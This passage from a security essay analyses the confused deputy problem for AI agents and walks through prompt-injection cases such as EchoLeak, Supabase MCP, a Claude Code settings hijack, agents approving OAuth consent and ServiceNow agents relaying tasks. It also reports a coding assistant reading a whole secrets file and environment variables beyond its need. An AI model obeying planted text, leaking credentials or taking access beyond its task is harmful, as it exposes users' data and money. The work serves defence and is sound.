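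2. The compiler could also produce debugging output. A customer who wanted this typed the name of a file to receive it.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. One customer learned the name and typed it as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file.
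5. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL and had stolen no password. Every check had worked as its designers intended.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. If the compiler refused to write in other people's directories, customers would lose a useful feature. If it refused any name in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access who might want output there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever the company added a sensitive file. The code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers later gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX.

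Narrower permissions would not have been enough either. If the compiler could write only to STAT, a customer could still name STAT and destroy the statistics. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, makes this clearer with a version in which the compiler itself has to update the billing file and so must keep that permission. The attack becomes possible when a new feature lets users choose where the debugging output goes.

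### Ambient authority

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler's authority came from two sources. The customer lent it her permissions by running it, and the company had given it permission to write in SYSX. It needed the company's permission to save the statistics and should have used only the customer's permission for the debugging output. But it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use for each write.

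This is an example of *ambient authority*, permission that applies to any request a program makes, whatever caused the request. The program names only an operation and an object, and the system checks whether the program may perform that operation on that object. The operating system treated the name BILL the same way whether a programmer had written it into the compiler or a customer had typed it.

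The support assistant's service account also gives it ambient authority, since the account's permissions apply whatever text led the model to make a request.

Limiting the compiler to permissions it shared with the customer would have protected BILL but also stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, because the customer had no permission to write to STAT. The compiler needed to use different authority for different files.

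Tymshare's engineers tried adding a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. When the compiler used the customer's authority, a request to open BILL failed, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

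### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it in a particular way. The compiler would start with a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would then use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output.

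A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would not have to recognise BILL as sensitive or work out who was allowed to write to it.

Modern operating systems can do something similar with ordinary files. The program that starts the compiler opens the output file with the customer's permissions and passes the compiler the open file. If the customer names BILL as the output file, opening it fails and the compiler never receives it.

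Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on capabilities, so he had an interest in arguing for them. But other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) rejected the common view that capability systems are formally equivalent to access control lists, which record who may use each object. According to a later summary of the paper, also titled *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), they concluded that confused deputy problems are inherent in systems with ambient authority.

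### A narrow and a broad definition

Researchers who apply the term to AI agents do not all mean the same thing by it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use a narrow definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone who wants access and a resource they may use. An agent is a confused deputy when it uses a resource for which

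(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

An agent can have access to a resource that the user who gave it the task may not use. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database but asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access and answers the question. The same problem occurred in Okta's test, in which an engineer's agent received permission to read every salary.

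Surapani and colleagues use a broader definition that includes untrusted content that takes effect with a user's authority. Mellafe Zuvic similarly describes a privileged component that misuses its authority because of input an attacker controls. Under this definition, the person without permission may be someone who has never used the agent but wrote text that it reads.

Hardy's case meets both definitions, because the customer who ran the compiler also chose the harmful file name. With an AI agent, the user and the author of the harmful text may be different people.

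Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise her inbox. The assistant uses a token that carries only her permissions. One email contains a planted instruction to forward a contract from her files to an outside address, and the assistant obeys.

| Case | Does the user lack permission? | Does the author of the text lack permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names the billing file | Yes | Yes, the same person |
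| Employee asks for everyone's salaries | Yes | Yes, the same person |
| Planted email has the user's own contract forwarded | No | Yes |

The assistant is a confused deputy under the broad definition because the sender of the planted email had no right to the contract. The narrow definition excludes it because the employee is allowed to read the contract and send email.

Hardy's explanation fits this case less well than the broad definition suggests. The assistant has only one source of authority, the employee's token, so it cannot have confused her authority with its own, and letting it choose which authority to use would achieve nothing. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper about agents that leak data after reading web pages, distinguishes traditional cases, where it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving, from cases like this one, where it is unclear what the principal intended.

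Siu and colleagues would still call the forwarded contract an attack. They classify it as indirect prompt injection, which requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. The disagreement over the name affects which fix a company chooses. Limiting each agent to permissions it shares with its user prevents the salary case but does not protect the contract. A company that had read only the narrow definition might still believe it had solved its confused deputy problem.

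The broad definition, by contrast, can include too much. A customer cannot issue refunds, but her email about a missing parcel may properly lead the assistant to issue one. If the parcel really is missing, the refund policy entitles her to that use of the company's authority. The broad definition therefore has to specify that the author of the input had no such entitlement.

Siu and colleagues try to handle this by checking whether an action serves the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow an online recipe, the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger, but obeying it is fine. In a harder example, the recipe page also tells the agent which payment card to use for the ingredients. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card.

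Their formula does not give that result. It accepts an instruction if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the task, and it separately requires every action to serve the task. Any action that meets the second requirement also passes the source test, so the source test rejects nothing further. A definition that covers the payment card case has to consider both whether a call serves the task and who may choose each value in it.

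### ConfusedPilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to apply the confused deputy idea to retrieval systems. It tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's documents. The attacker was an employee who could store and share documents but could not change a colleague's request to Copilot.

In the paper's example, a regional manager's sales report showed rising revenue. A saleswoman added a false report that showed falling revenue and recommended closing the region's sales operations. When a sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, so he could have noticed the conflict.

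The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report took priority over all others, and Copilot left the genuine report out of its answer. Another sentence made Copilot omit the link to her report, so the director could not check who had written it. A third addition marked the report as confidential, and Copilot then refused to answer the question, even though the genuine report was still available.

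False reports of the first kind began to affect answers between 74 seconds and about seven minutes after the researchers added them. The delay grew with the number of documents on the topic. Because deleting a document did not immediately remove it from the index, a deleted false report continued to influence answers for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. The false figures could affect answers for much longer if the director copied them into a new document, because Copilot could then use that document as a source.

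RoyChowdhury and colleagues call their threat model analogous to the classical confused deputy, but most of their attacks do not meet the narrow definition. The director was allowed to read both sales reports, and the saleswoman did not gain access to any of his documents. She used Copilot's credibility to mislead him, but credibility is not a permission that an operating system can check. The attack closest to the narrow definition involves a confidential document that its owner shares by mistake. If Copilot indexes the document before the owner withdraws access, it may reveal the contents to someone who can no longer open the original.

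The researchers presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. On their project page, *ConfusedPilot*, they report the same problem in retrieval systems that use models from OpenAI and others. They mainly blame poor access control and data security, and recommend dividing up company data, scanning prompts for attacks and checking answers.

Poor access control explains the leaked document better than it explains the false sales report. The saleswoman was entitled to share a report with the director, so correct permissions would not have stopped her. The paper gives a better explanation, that Copilot's prompt does not separate retrieved data from instructions. It also explains why complete separation would interfere with some legitimate requests. If an employee asks for a report that follows a tutorial in the company's files, the assistant has to follow the tutorial's instructions.

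Later work deals with unauthorised actions rather than false answers. *Silent Egress* and Mellafe Zuvic's audit both concern agents that can send data or move money, so the deputy has real permissions to misuse.

### An inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, David C wrote that the confused deputy is a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection is. He cautioned, however, that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because it does not separate instructions from data. Developers can therefore only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggested, a language model may be the wrong choice.

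Hardy's case supports the first part of this argument. His repair was possible because separate parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so the programmers could give each part the right capability. An agent lacks this separation. Its model may produce the same call to forward a contract whether the employee or a stranger asked for it, so a programmer cannot decide in advance whose authority that call should use.

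Having the model declare its purpose does not restore the separation, because planted text can influence the declaration too. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a declared purpose for every tool call, but uses it only to restrict the call to purposes the company has approved for that tool. It does not treat the declaration as evidence of good behaviour.

But David C's statement that the risk "can't be mitigated" is too strong if it refers to the whole system. Hardy's repair let the compiler open only files that the company or the customer had given it, but did not make it any better at recognising dangerous file names. A company can limit an agent in the same way without making the model harder to fool.

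For the message from customer 4417, the surrounding software could give the model only the capabilities to open her record, reply to her address and issue one refund on her order. A planted instruction could name another customer's record, but the model would have no capability to open it. The model could still issue a refund she did not deserve, or include internal notes from her record in the reply.

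Capabilities therefore limit the objects an agent can touch, but the model may still choose wrongly among them. If an assistant can read five files and write to three recipients, it can send a file to a recipient in fifteen ways, and the employee may have wanted only one. She could choose the file and recipient herself, and the software could issue a capability for that combination alone. This would prevent the model from choosing wrongly, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an assistant. David C's argument is strongest for tasks where the user wants the model to make such choices after it has read a stranger's text.

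Surapani and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" in a strict capability system. This may be true under the narrow definition, but it does not hold under the broad definition they use for prompt injection. They also point out that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much authority, and that no agent framework in the literature they reviewed enforces strict capabilities throughout.

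Newer designs therefore add other restrictions. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a capability also specifies who may use it, for what purpose and where data may go. This could stop the agent from sending the contract to a stranger in response to the planted email, unless the stranger's address was already a permitted destination.

AgentCap checks where important values in a call came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent may have a valid capability for sending money, even one that works only once and expires after 30 seconds, but AgentCap blocks the payment if the attacker's account number appears only in untrusted text. It allows the same kind of payment when the recipient comes from the user's request or another trusted source.

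Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks. With GPT-5.4 as the model, none of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo or the 1,054 on InjecAgent succeeded. They ran each test once. The protection also depends on the company labelling its sources correctly.

The check also seems to allow some wrong choices, because it determines whether a value appears in a trusted source, not whether the user meant it for that particular call. If an employee's request mentions both her accountant and a supplier, a planted email might still lead the agent to send the supplier the file meant for the accountant. With the support assistant, the company could at least prevent planted text from redirecting money by requiring every refund to go to the card that paid for the order.

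## Four ways valid credentials are misused

The right response to a misled agent depends on how it misused its credential. Replacing the key helps if an attacker has a copy, but achieves little if the agent is still making harmful calls itself. The documented cases take four forms:

- *Use in place*: the agent makes the harmful call itself, and the credential stays where it belongs.
- *Disclosure*: the agent reveals a credential, which the attacker then uses from somewhere else.
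- *Enlargement*: the agent obtains authority that its task never needed, for itself or for someone else.
- *Relay*: the agent passes the planted instruction to another agent that can do more.

One attack can combine several of these.

### Use in place

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email from any outside address could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's confidential data to a stranger. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account of the flaw, which they called EchoLeak.

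Copilot worked with the employee's own read access. It could search her mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the company's SharePoint sites, but it could not send email. The attacker had no access to Copilot and, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), only needed to be able to send the employee a message.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each of them:

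1. A filter looked for planted instructions before they reached the model. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the filter let it through.
2. The email still had to turn up when the employee asked Copilot a question. The researchers made it long and gave it sections on many topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that a wide range of questions could retrieve part of it.
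3. The model followed the instruction to put the most sensitive information in its prompt into the address of an image, the route that ForcedLeak also used. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it overlooked a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser would load images only from a list of approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service delivered the data to the attacker's server.

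The employee only asked an ordinary question. The email also included instructions for Copilot not to mention it, so at most she would have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral describe the result as full privilege escalation, which is true only for the attacker, because Copilot read only what the employee could already read. According to Ravia, the attack could leak whatever was in the model's prompt, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had retrieved. The damage therefore depended partly on what the employee asked. A question about holiday rules would probably have exposed less than one about a planned merger.

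Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Customers did not have to do anything, and Ravia believes no administrator setting could have protected them earlier. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked against a live product.

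The agent in the other well-known case from 2025 had a much more powerful credential. Supabase hosts databases for software developers and offers an MCP server that connects them to AI assistants. The security company General Analysis showed how a customer's support ticket could exploit that connection. Willison (2025) summarises the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor accesses the database with the service_role key, which bypasses *row-level security*, the rules that determine which rows each user may see.

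Listing tickets requires only read access to the tickets, but this key could read and change the whole database. One ticket contained a planted instruction to read a private table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the assistant obeyed, the customer who had filed the ticket could read the private data there. The table was called "integration_tokens", so it presumably held credentials for other services. In that case, using the key in place would also have disclosed those credentials to the customer.

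Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak and that row-level security remained fully enforced. It also acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. These statements are compatible, since a database can enforce its rules on ordinary accounts while exempting a special one. The assistant was using the special account, so the rules did not restrict it.

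Supabase had already tried to protect the model by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them and by experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers not to connect agents to production data. This advice is hard to follow for many of its customers, who build applications alone and have no separate test database.

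Supabase also recommends limiting the server to one project and to read-only queries. Read-only access would have stopped the assistant from copying the table into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read the table and sent the data out through another tool. Willison therefore considers even a read-only connection very risky. Both limits are optional. Supabase includes them in the server addresses that its dashboard generates, but the short example in its setup instructions has neither. A developer who copies that example gives the assistant write access to every project in the organisation.

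### Disclosure

An agent can reveal a credential that never appears in its prompt. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* and Help Net Security describe October 2026 tests in which a planted instruction file led Claude Code to reveal one such credential, the user's login token.

Claude Code sends this token to Anthropic's service with each request. In a file, the researchers asked the agent to save a small change to its settings, which they described as being for the company's internal gateway. Claude Code then sent its requests, including the token, to a server that the researchers controlled. When they presented a captured token to Anthropic's service, it treated them as the user, which let them take over the account without running any code on the user's computer.

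The agent only had to change the address to which the surrounding software sent the token. It needed no special access to the token itself. A vault that keeps credentials away from the model would fail in the same way if the agent could edit the vault's list of permitted destinations.

Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong, but it still made the change in about half the tests. The outsider only had to get the file into a folder where the agent worked.

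The new setting also let the attacker's server respond in place of the model. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could send the agent instructions to run commands outside its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain them. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers ran code within the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent, which connected to their server immediately.

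Instead of calling for a patch, Forever advises users not to start coding agents in Downloads and to check the agent's settings for servers they did not add. Anyone who finds a planted file should assume that the token has leaked and replace it. A user who replaces the token before removing the malicious setting will send the new one to the attacker as well.

Forever did not find this attack in use. The researchers modelled their file on the one that had targeted Codex on a customer's computer. The tests show that the token can be captured and replayed, but not how often attackers do this.

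### Enlargement

When an outside application requests access to a user's account through OAuth, the service usually shows the user a consent screen. Attackers have long tried to trick people into approving malicious applications on this screen. Hossen (2026) tested in *The Agent Clicks Approve* whether attackers could trick a browser agent instead.

Hossen built the agents with an open-source framework and ran them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The page contained a two-sentence note that presented an access review as an obstacle to the export and linked to a consent page on another site. Anyone able to post on such a page could have written the note. The agent was using the user's signed-in browser session, so anything it approved counted as her decision.

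In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks listed in a guide. One task was to register a webhook that would send the account's future billing events to an address outside the company. The user had not chosen that address.

Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, with 53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, they did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. The requested permission's name, as shown on the consent page, contained the word "privileged". In ten runs, the page also included an instruction to review the request before approving it, and the agent still approved it.

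Hossen then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The agent still granted access in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, the same instruction cut this to 1 in 10. That version used standard OAuth wording and had labels in its code marking the note as untrusted, which a real attacker would be unlikely to include. The two versions also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But a company that tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have badly overestimated the protection.

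A check at the service worked much better. The service compared each request with the application and account, or the webhook address, named in the user's task. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service refused it every time. It also accepted all 73 requests that users had authorised. These results assume that the service has the details of the user's task, which Hossen's test supplied in advance. Extracting them from freely worded tasks would introduce errors.

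The planted note could still affect the user after the service refused. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the check, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for her. If she followed that advice, she would be giving the approval herself.

The 100% success rate applies to two models and one direct, visible note per scenario. On the labelled pages, an older model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with GPT-5.4. Hossen's server never asked the user to log in again. Real services sometimes do this for sensitive permissions or require an administrator's consent, and either step could interrupt the attack.

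The models also differed when Hossen asked them to approve access to one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, whereas GPT-5.5 never did so in eight runs and reported the mismatch. This suggests that a better model can catch some enlarged permission requests if the user names the exact permission, but most users who ask for a summary will not think to mention permissions.

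An approval outlasts the session in which the agent gave it. The third party now has its own valid credential, so closing the browser or replacing the agent's credential does not end the third party's access. To end it, the company has to find and revoke the grant.

In the cloud, an agent's authority can grow without a consent screen. On 18 August 2026, Pillar Security published an attack on the public code repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. It went from a public problem report to control over a Google Cloud project:

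1. Anyone could file a report, and an automated workflow used the agent to sort new ones. Planted text in a report could make the workflow run the attacker's commands, because the list of tools the agent could use did not work as intended.
2. The machine that ran the workflow held a cloud credentials file in plain text. The attacker could use it to log in as the workflow's service account.
3. That account had permission to impersonate other service accounts in the project. Through them, the attacker could obtain Editor rights, a broad role that allows changes to most of a project's resources.

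The second step is disclosure, and the third is enlargement. The attack depended on the right to act as other accounts, which the agent did not need for sorting problem reports.

Google replied that the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI's reports. This makes the demonstration less alarming, since an attacker would gain little from Editor rights over a sandbox. But the permission to impersonate other accounts came from Google's official component for running Gemini CLI in GitHub workflows, and Google directed users to a setup script that created the same configuration. A company that used the script could have had the same permission in a project with real customer data, although an attacker would still have needed a way to run commands there. Removing the impersonation permission would stop the attack at the third step, even if planted text still misled the agent.

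The script also followed common security advice by using Workload Identity Federation, which lets a workflow exchange its GitHub identity for cloud credentials instead of storing a permanent key. But this did not limit what the resulting account could do.

### Relay

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal support tickets. Its AI platform, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and share tasks. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed in 2025 how someone with few permissions could exploit this.

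Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user with an instruction in its description. The instruction was to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, enlisting other agents if one agent could not do it alone. An administrator then asked an agent to work on the ticket, and the agent read the instruction. Because its job was to read and categorise tickets, it passed the work to a second agent that could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

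The second agent had more tools than the first, but both had the administrator's access because Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. An auditor who looked only at the first agent's tools would have considered it nearly harmless. David C's rule of lowering a model's privileges to those of the text's author would have blocked the copy, because the ticket's author could not read the confidential ticket.

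In other tests, Costello got agents to assign the administrator role to a malicious user, which combines relay with enlargement. Where email was set up, agents could also send record contents to an outside address.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. The attack relied on three default settings: the available models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and the agents could discover each other. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

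Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action of any tool that can change records or send email. It also recommends putting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, so that a misled agent can recruit fewer others. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such attacks, but both measures use settings that ServiceNow already provides. People who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully, a risk Supabase warns its own customers about.

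### Stolen tokens and no misled model

Some incidents involving AI agents are ordinary thefts. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

According to The Record, the attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, explored the company's systems and then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud. That environment held the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services, so the attacker did not have to mislead Drift's model. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift itself, SecurityWeek reports.

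Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August and searched it for further credentials, such as Amazon access keys and passwords. The attacker got in with valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google therefore advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, whichever service it was for.

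Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Revocation is the right response when a credential is stolen or disclosed, because the attacker has a copy of it. Revocation would have done little against EchoLeak, which would have worked again as soon as the employee logged back in. A perfect filter for planted instructions would also not have protected Drift's customers.

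Writers on agent security sometimes confuse these cases. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that routes companies' requests to AI models, as evidence that misled agents are a practical danger. The attackers stole cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. But Hartman describes an attack on the software supply chain, in which the attackers took keys from a program that stored many of them. The incident is good evidence against keeping so many long-lived keys in one place, but it does not show how often planted text succeeds in misleading agents.

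### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also expose credentials when nobody is trying to make it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that contained an access token for GitLab, where the code was stored. The file also contained production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

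The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it exposed more credentials by retrieving all of the computer's environment variables, which are stored values where developers often keep passwords. The assistant eventually noticed and recommended replacing the credentials.

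The first part of this case resembles disclosure and the second resembles enlargement, but nobody had written an instruction to cause either, so a filter for planted text would have found nothing to block. The assistant needed one token and took everything stored near it. If the engineer's company had stored the GitLab token separately and given the assistant only that, the assistant could not have reached the other credentials, with or without an attacker.

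A second NordLayer case is less clear. A company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal documentation. An employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The assistant gained access that the company had apparently meant to withhold, but the employee had suggested the workaround, probably for convenience.

Developers can also publish an agent's credentials by accident. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 exposed secrets in public files connected with Claude Code's settings. The secrets included a database vendor's administrator key and the owner password for a database of medical records. When a developer permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings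 file inside the project. Claude Code configures the code-tracking software on that computer to ignore the file, but this exclusion is not copied with the project to other computers.

Claude had co-written the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent this. Anyone who finds one of these secrets can use it as the Drift attacker used stolen tokens, so an accidental exposure can lead to misuse by an outsider months later.

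### What token settings can stop

Companies commonly try to limit such damage with tokens that expire quickly, work only for their sender or carry few permissions. Hartman proposes combining all three in a *credential broker*, a program that issues the agent a new token for each action. In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors cloud systems receives a token that lasts 60 seconds and can only read performance data. Hartman argues that an attacker who misleads the agent at that point can access only this data, because the agent does not yet have its tokens for the database or the messaging service.

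This overstates what the short lifetime achieves. When a token expires, the misled agent can ask the broker for another, and querying the database is part of its normal work. The attack then continues only if the broker grants the request, a decision Hartman's design also provides for. EchoLeak needed only one answer from Copilot, which takes seconds.

Short lifetimes help more once a credential has leaked, provided the leak has stopped. As long as the malicious setting remained in place, Claude Code would send a fresh token with its next request. In the Drift case, the attacker also stole *refresh tokens*, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

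A sender-bound token would probably have prevented replay of the captured login, because a DPoP signature made for the attacker's server would not be valid at Anthropic's. The protection is weaker when the attacker can run commands on the agent's machine, as in the Gemini CLI case, because those commands may also be able to use the private key.

Narrow permissions can help against all four forms, but they stop an attack completely only if the harmful operation is outside the agent's job. Copilot had no permission to send email, but the data leaked in an image address instead. In the ServiceNow case, limiting the first agent to a few tools was not enough, because it could recruit another agent with more.

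| Form | Short-lived tokens | Sender-bound tokens | Narrow scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in place | No. The agent acts while its token is valid. | No. The rightful sender makes the call. | Partly. They block operations outside the agent's job. |
| Disclosure | Partly. They shorten the replay if the leak has stopped. | Usually, unless the attacker can also use the private key. | Partly. They limit what the copied token can do. |
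| Enlargement | No. The new permission can outlast the token. | No. The rightful sender asks for the permission. | Yes, if the agent's account cannot grant access or impersonate other accounts. |
| Relay | No. The second agent uses its own valid access. | No. Each agent is a rightful sender. | Only if they also limit the agent that receives the instruction. |
| Theft without a misled model | Partly, unless the thief also has refresh tokens. | Usually, unless the thief also has the private key. | Partly. They limit what the stolen token can do. |

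## Putting identities and inputs into one threat model

A company that reviews the support assistant's permissions separately from its sources of text may find nothing wrong with either, because the assistant needs to read email and issue refunds. The danger is that an email could cause the assistant to issue a refund it shouldn't. A threat model for an agent therefore has to record permissions and sources of text together and work out, for each person who can put text before the model, what actions that text could cause.

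### Two graphs

Surapani and colleagues recommend drawing two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where text comes from and where it can flow. For the support assistant, they look roughly like this:

- *Authority*: The company gives the assistant an account that can open the mailbox, the customer database and the payment system. An employee lends it a token for searching documents.
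- *Text*: A stranger's email enters the mailbox and then the prompt. From there it can influence tool calls, replies and saved notes, and the saved notes return to the prompt in later conversations.

The mailbox appears in both graphs, in one as a system the assistant may open and in the other as a source of text from anyone who knows the address. The customer database also appears in both, because it contains records the assistant may read and delivery instructions that customers typed themselves. Surapani and colleagues locate the problem of prompt injection in these shared points.

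The authority arrow runs from the assistant to the mailbox, and the text arrow runs from the mailbox to the assistant. Every permission to read should therefore have a matching arrow in the text graph, so the company can find inputs it has forgotten by looking for read permissions without one.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a framework that builds a similar graph while agents run. Its nodes are users, agents, tools and retrieval databases. Each tool call adds a node, and each result adds an arrow back to the agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message, and the graph grows when that agent contacts a second agent that manages system settings.

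A live graph records only the paths that text has already taken, so it omits other possible paths that a threat model must include. The framework also clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each round. For an assistant that keeps notes between conversations, the graph has to last longer.

### Calculating reach

A writer's *reach* is the set of operations that the writer's text could cause if the model obeyed it. The company can calculate it in five steps:

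1. List every identity that the assistant can use, with its permissions. Include tokens borrowed from users.
2. List every input and everyone who can write it, including people whose words an employee or a program copies there.
3. For each writer, follow the text to every session it can enter. A *session* here is a stretch of work in which the model has one prompt and a fixed set of tools.
4. Combine everything the model can do in those sessions.
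5. If one of those sessions can pass text to another, add the other session as well. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

As a formula, the reach of a writer *w* is

Reach(w) = ⋃ E(s), for every session s in S(w)

S(w) is the set of sessions that the writer's text can enter, directly or through other sessions. E(s) is the effective authority in session s, and ⋃ joins the sets of operations into one.

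The fifth step is easy to leave out. For example, a calculation that covered only the first agent's tools would have missed the ServiceNow attack.

The company also has to consider what the operations can do together, such as reading records and then emailing them out. Surapani and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this problem, in which a personal assistant combines calendar, location, email and contact data and infers relationships that none of those sources reveals on its own.

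The result will miss anything left off the two lists. Employees sometimes set up *shadow agents*, which are assistants or scripts that the organisation has never registered. Surapani and colleagues advise companies to record each agent's tools, the data sources that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person accountable for it. This register would supply most of the information needed for the first two steps. They also warn that people tend to avoid registration when it is burdensome, so the approved route has to be the easier one.

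### The support assistant worked through

Suppose the company's support system uses three identities:

| Identity | What it can do | What chooses its calls |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler account | Read 20,000 documents and copy them to the index | Fixed code |
| Assistant account | Read 8,000 customer records, email any address and issue refunds of up to $500 each | The model |
| Employee's delegated token | Search the 6,000 indexed documents she may read and add notes to customer files | The model |

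The crawler can read the most documents, but its account does not directly extend an outsider's reach, because no model chooses its calls and a planted sentence cannot change which calls it makes. The crawler matters because it adds documents to the index, including 14,000 that this employee may not read. If the search stopped filtering by her permissions, an outsider could reach 20,000 documents instead of 6,000.

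The assistant has five inputs:

| Input | Who writes it | How an outsider's words can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Anyone who has the support address | The outsider sends an email. |
| Web pages | Site owners and people who post on their sites | The outsider runs a site or posts on one that the assistant opens. |
| Staff notes | Support employees and the assistant | An employee or the assistant copies text from an email. |
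| Policy documents | Three managers | A manager pastes in text from outside. |
| Memory | The assistant | The assistant saves a note after reading the outsider's text. |

In the original design, the harness puts all five inputs into one prompt and offers the model every tool. Everyone who can write any of these inputs could therefore cause the same operations. This includes a stranger with an email account as well as the three managers, who went through a hiring process and need a password to edit the refund policy.

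That reach is larger than the $500 limit suggests, because the limit applies to each refund separately. If all 8,000 customers had a refundable order of at least $500 and nothing else capped the total, planted text could trigger $4 million in refunds. Restricting refunds to the original card would keep that money from the attacker, but the company would still lose it.

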